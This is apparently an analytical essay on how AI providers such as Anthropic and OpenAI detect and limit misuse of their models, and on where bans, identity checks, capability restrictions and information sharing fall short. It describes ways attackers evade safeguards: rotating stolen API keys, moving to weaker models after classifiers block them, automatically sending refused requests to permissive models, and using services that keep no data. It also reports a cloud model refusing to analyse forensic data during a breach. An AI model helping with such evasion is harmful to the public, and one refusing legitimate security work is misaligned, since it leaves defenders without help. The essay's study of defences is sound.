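Nobody can calculate a monitor's recall from these reports, because the number of campaigns it missed is unknown. A provider that finds 20 campaigns may have caught 80% of 25 or 1% of 2,000. The published cases are also not representative of the detected ones, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel.

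The missed campaigns probably also differ from the detected ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes fraudulent job applicants who seem to have used AI at every step. This made them more efficient, but it also let OpenAI see their whole operation. An attacker who sends a monitored service only the few questions that a weak model can't answer reveals much less.

Logs like those that Talos collected could help to estimate the missing number. If researchers found 50 campaigns in exposed logs from one service, and the provider had already detected 10 of them, that would suggest a recall of about 20%. Recall for careful attackers would probably be lower, because people who leave their logs exposed are likely to make other mistakes that help the provider detect them. The researchers and the provider would also have to compare their records to make this estimate.

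### Bans and their limits

When Anthropic identifies an operation, it usually bans every account it can link to the operation. These bans interrupt attackers, but several have soon returned. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. One of the platform's users had sought help with a plan to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The operators regained access within days and were using accounts under new identities within weeks. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. OpenAI believes that a network it banned for posting political comments in the Philippines also tried several times to return.

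A ban also doesn't undo the help attackers have already received. The group in Yemen had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to design a mass-surveillance system for the state intelligence service, and the system runs on local models that Anthropic can't switch off.

Reviewing an account's history works poorly when the attacker is using someone else's account. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, which are credentials that let a program use a service. The hacker switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' real owners. If a provider disables a stolen key, the attacker may have others, and the customer's software stops working until the customer replaces the key.

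Investigators also need records to review. The chikungunya platform sent requests through a service that retained no data, and its users could still reach Claude through such services after the bans. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires some data retention. Retention reduces privacy, and some customers resisted Anthropic's 30-day rule for that reason.

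### Identity checks

When Anthropic detects signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. In principle, this makes it harder to spread fragments over many accounts. Anthropic doesn't report how many attackers the checks have stopped or how many honest users have failed them.

Experience at other companies suggests that determined criminals can get past identity checks. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report did so on exchanges and marketplaces, and also took over sessions that victims had verified themselves. Stolen API keys create the same problem as stolen sessions, because the person who passed the check is the victim.

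Identity checks also burden honest users, who have to give a company sensitive documents that it might misuse or lose. People without acceptable documents may lose access. Dissidents and others with good reasons to stay anonymous might avoid the service.

### Restricted access to risky capabilities

A provider can also reserve some capabilities for people it has approved. Anthropic came to favour this approach for biology after examining five cases in which working scientists hid their location or the purpose of their research. The same work could lead to a treatment or a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It argues that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such research, so a provider can safely offer the most advanced capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

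Some evidence suggests that restrictions reduce uplift. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that the researcher received mainly clerical help. The company is judging its own safeguards, but its estimate is consistent with the limited abilities of those models.

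Restrictions can also lead attackers to switch models. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. The developers of the chikungunya platform automated a similar switch by using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. This resembles the combinations of models that Jones and colleagues studied, although the platform seems to have redirected whole requests instead of splitting them.

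Checking a user's profession may not reveal what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the overall goal. In effect, the programme split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces among its researchers. A provider that correctly verified each of these scientists as an honest researcher could still help to build a weapon.

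Broad restrictions also affect a lot of harmless work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Cisco Talos reports a related problem for security teams in *The story behind the intelligence*. When the AI company Hugging Face was breached in July 2026, its main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response. A programme for trusted users might prevent such delays, but only for organisations that join before they need it.

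### Sharing information between providers

Attackers sometimes use models from more than one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different points in their work. The dating studio used Claude for conversations and other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and produce images. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies but doesn't report what they did with the information.

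A case from Kenya gives clearer evidence that sharing can work. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to OpenAI's service. Anthropic investigated and found an account mass-producing political posts designed to look like the views of ordinary Kenyans. It removed the account and built a way to detect similar behaviour. The posts were not a split task, so the case doesn't show that two companies can put together fragments that neither finds suspicious.

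Sharing also reduces privacy, because information about users can reach companies they have never dealt with. A mistaken warning could make several providers suspect the same honest person. In many cases, Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as the web domains and network addresses an attacker uses. These reveal less than conversations would, but they connect an attacker's accounts at two companies only if the attacker uses the same domains or addresses with both.
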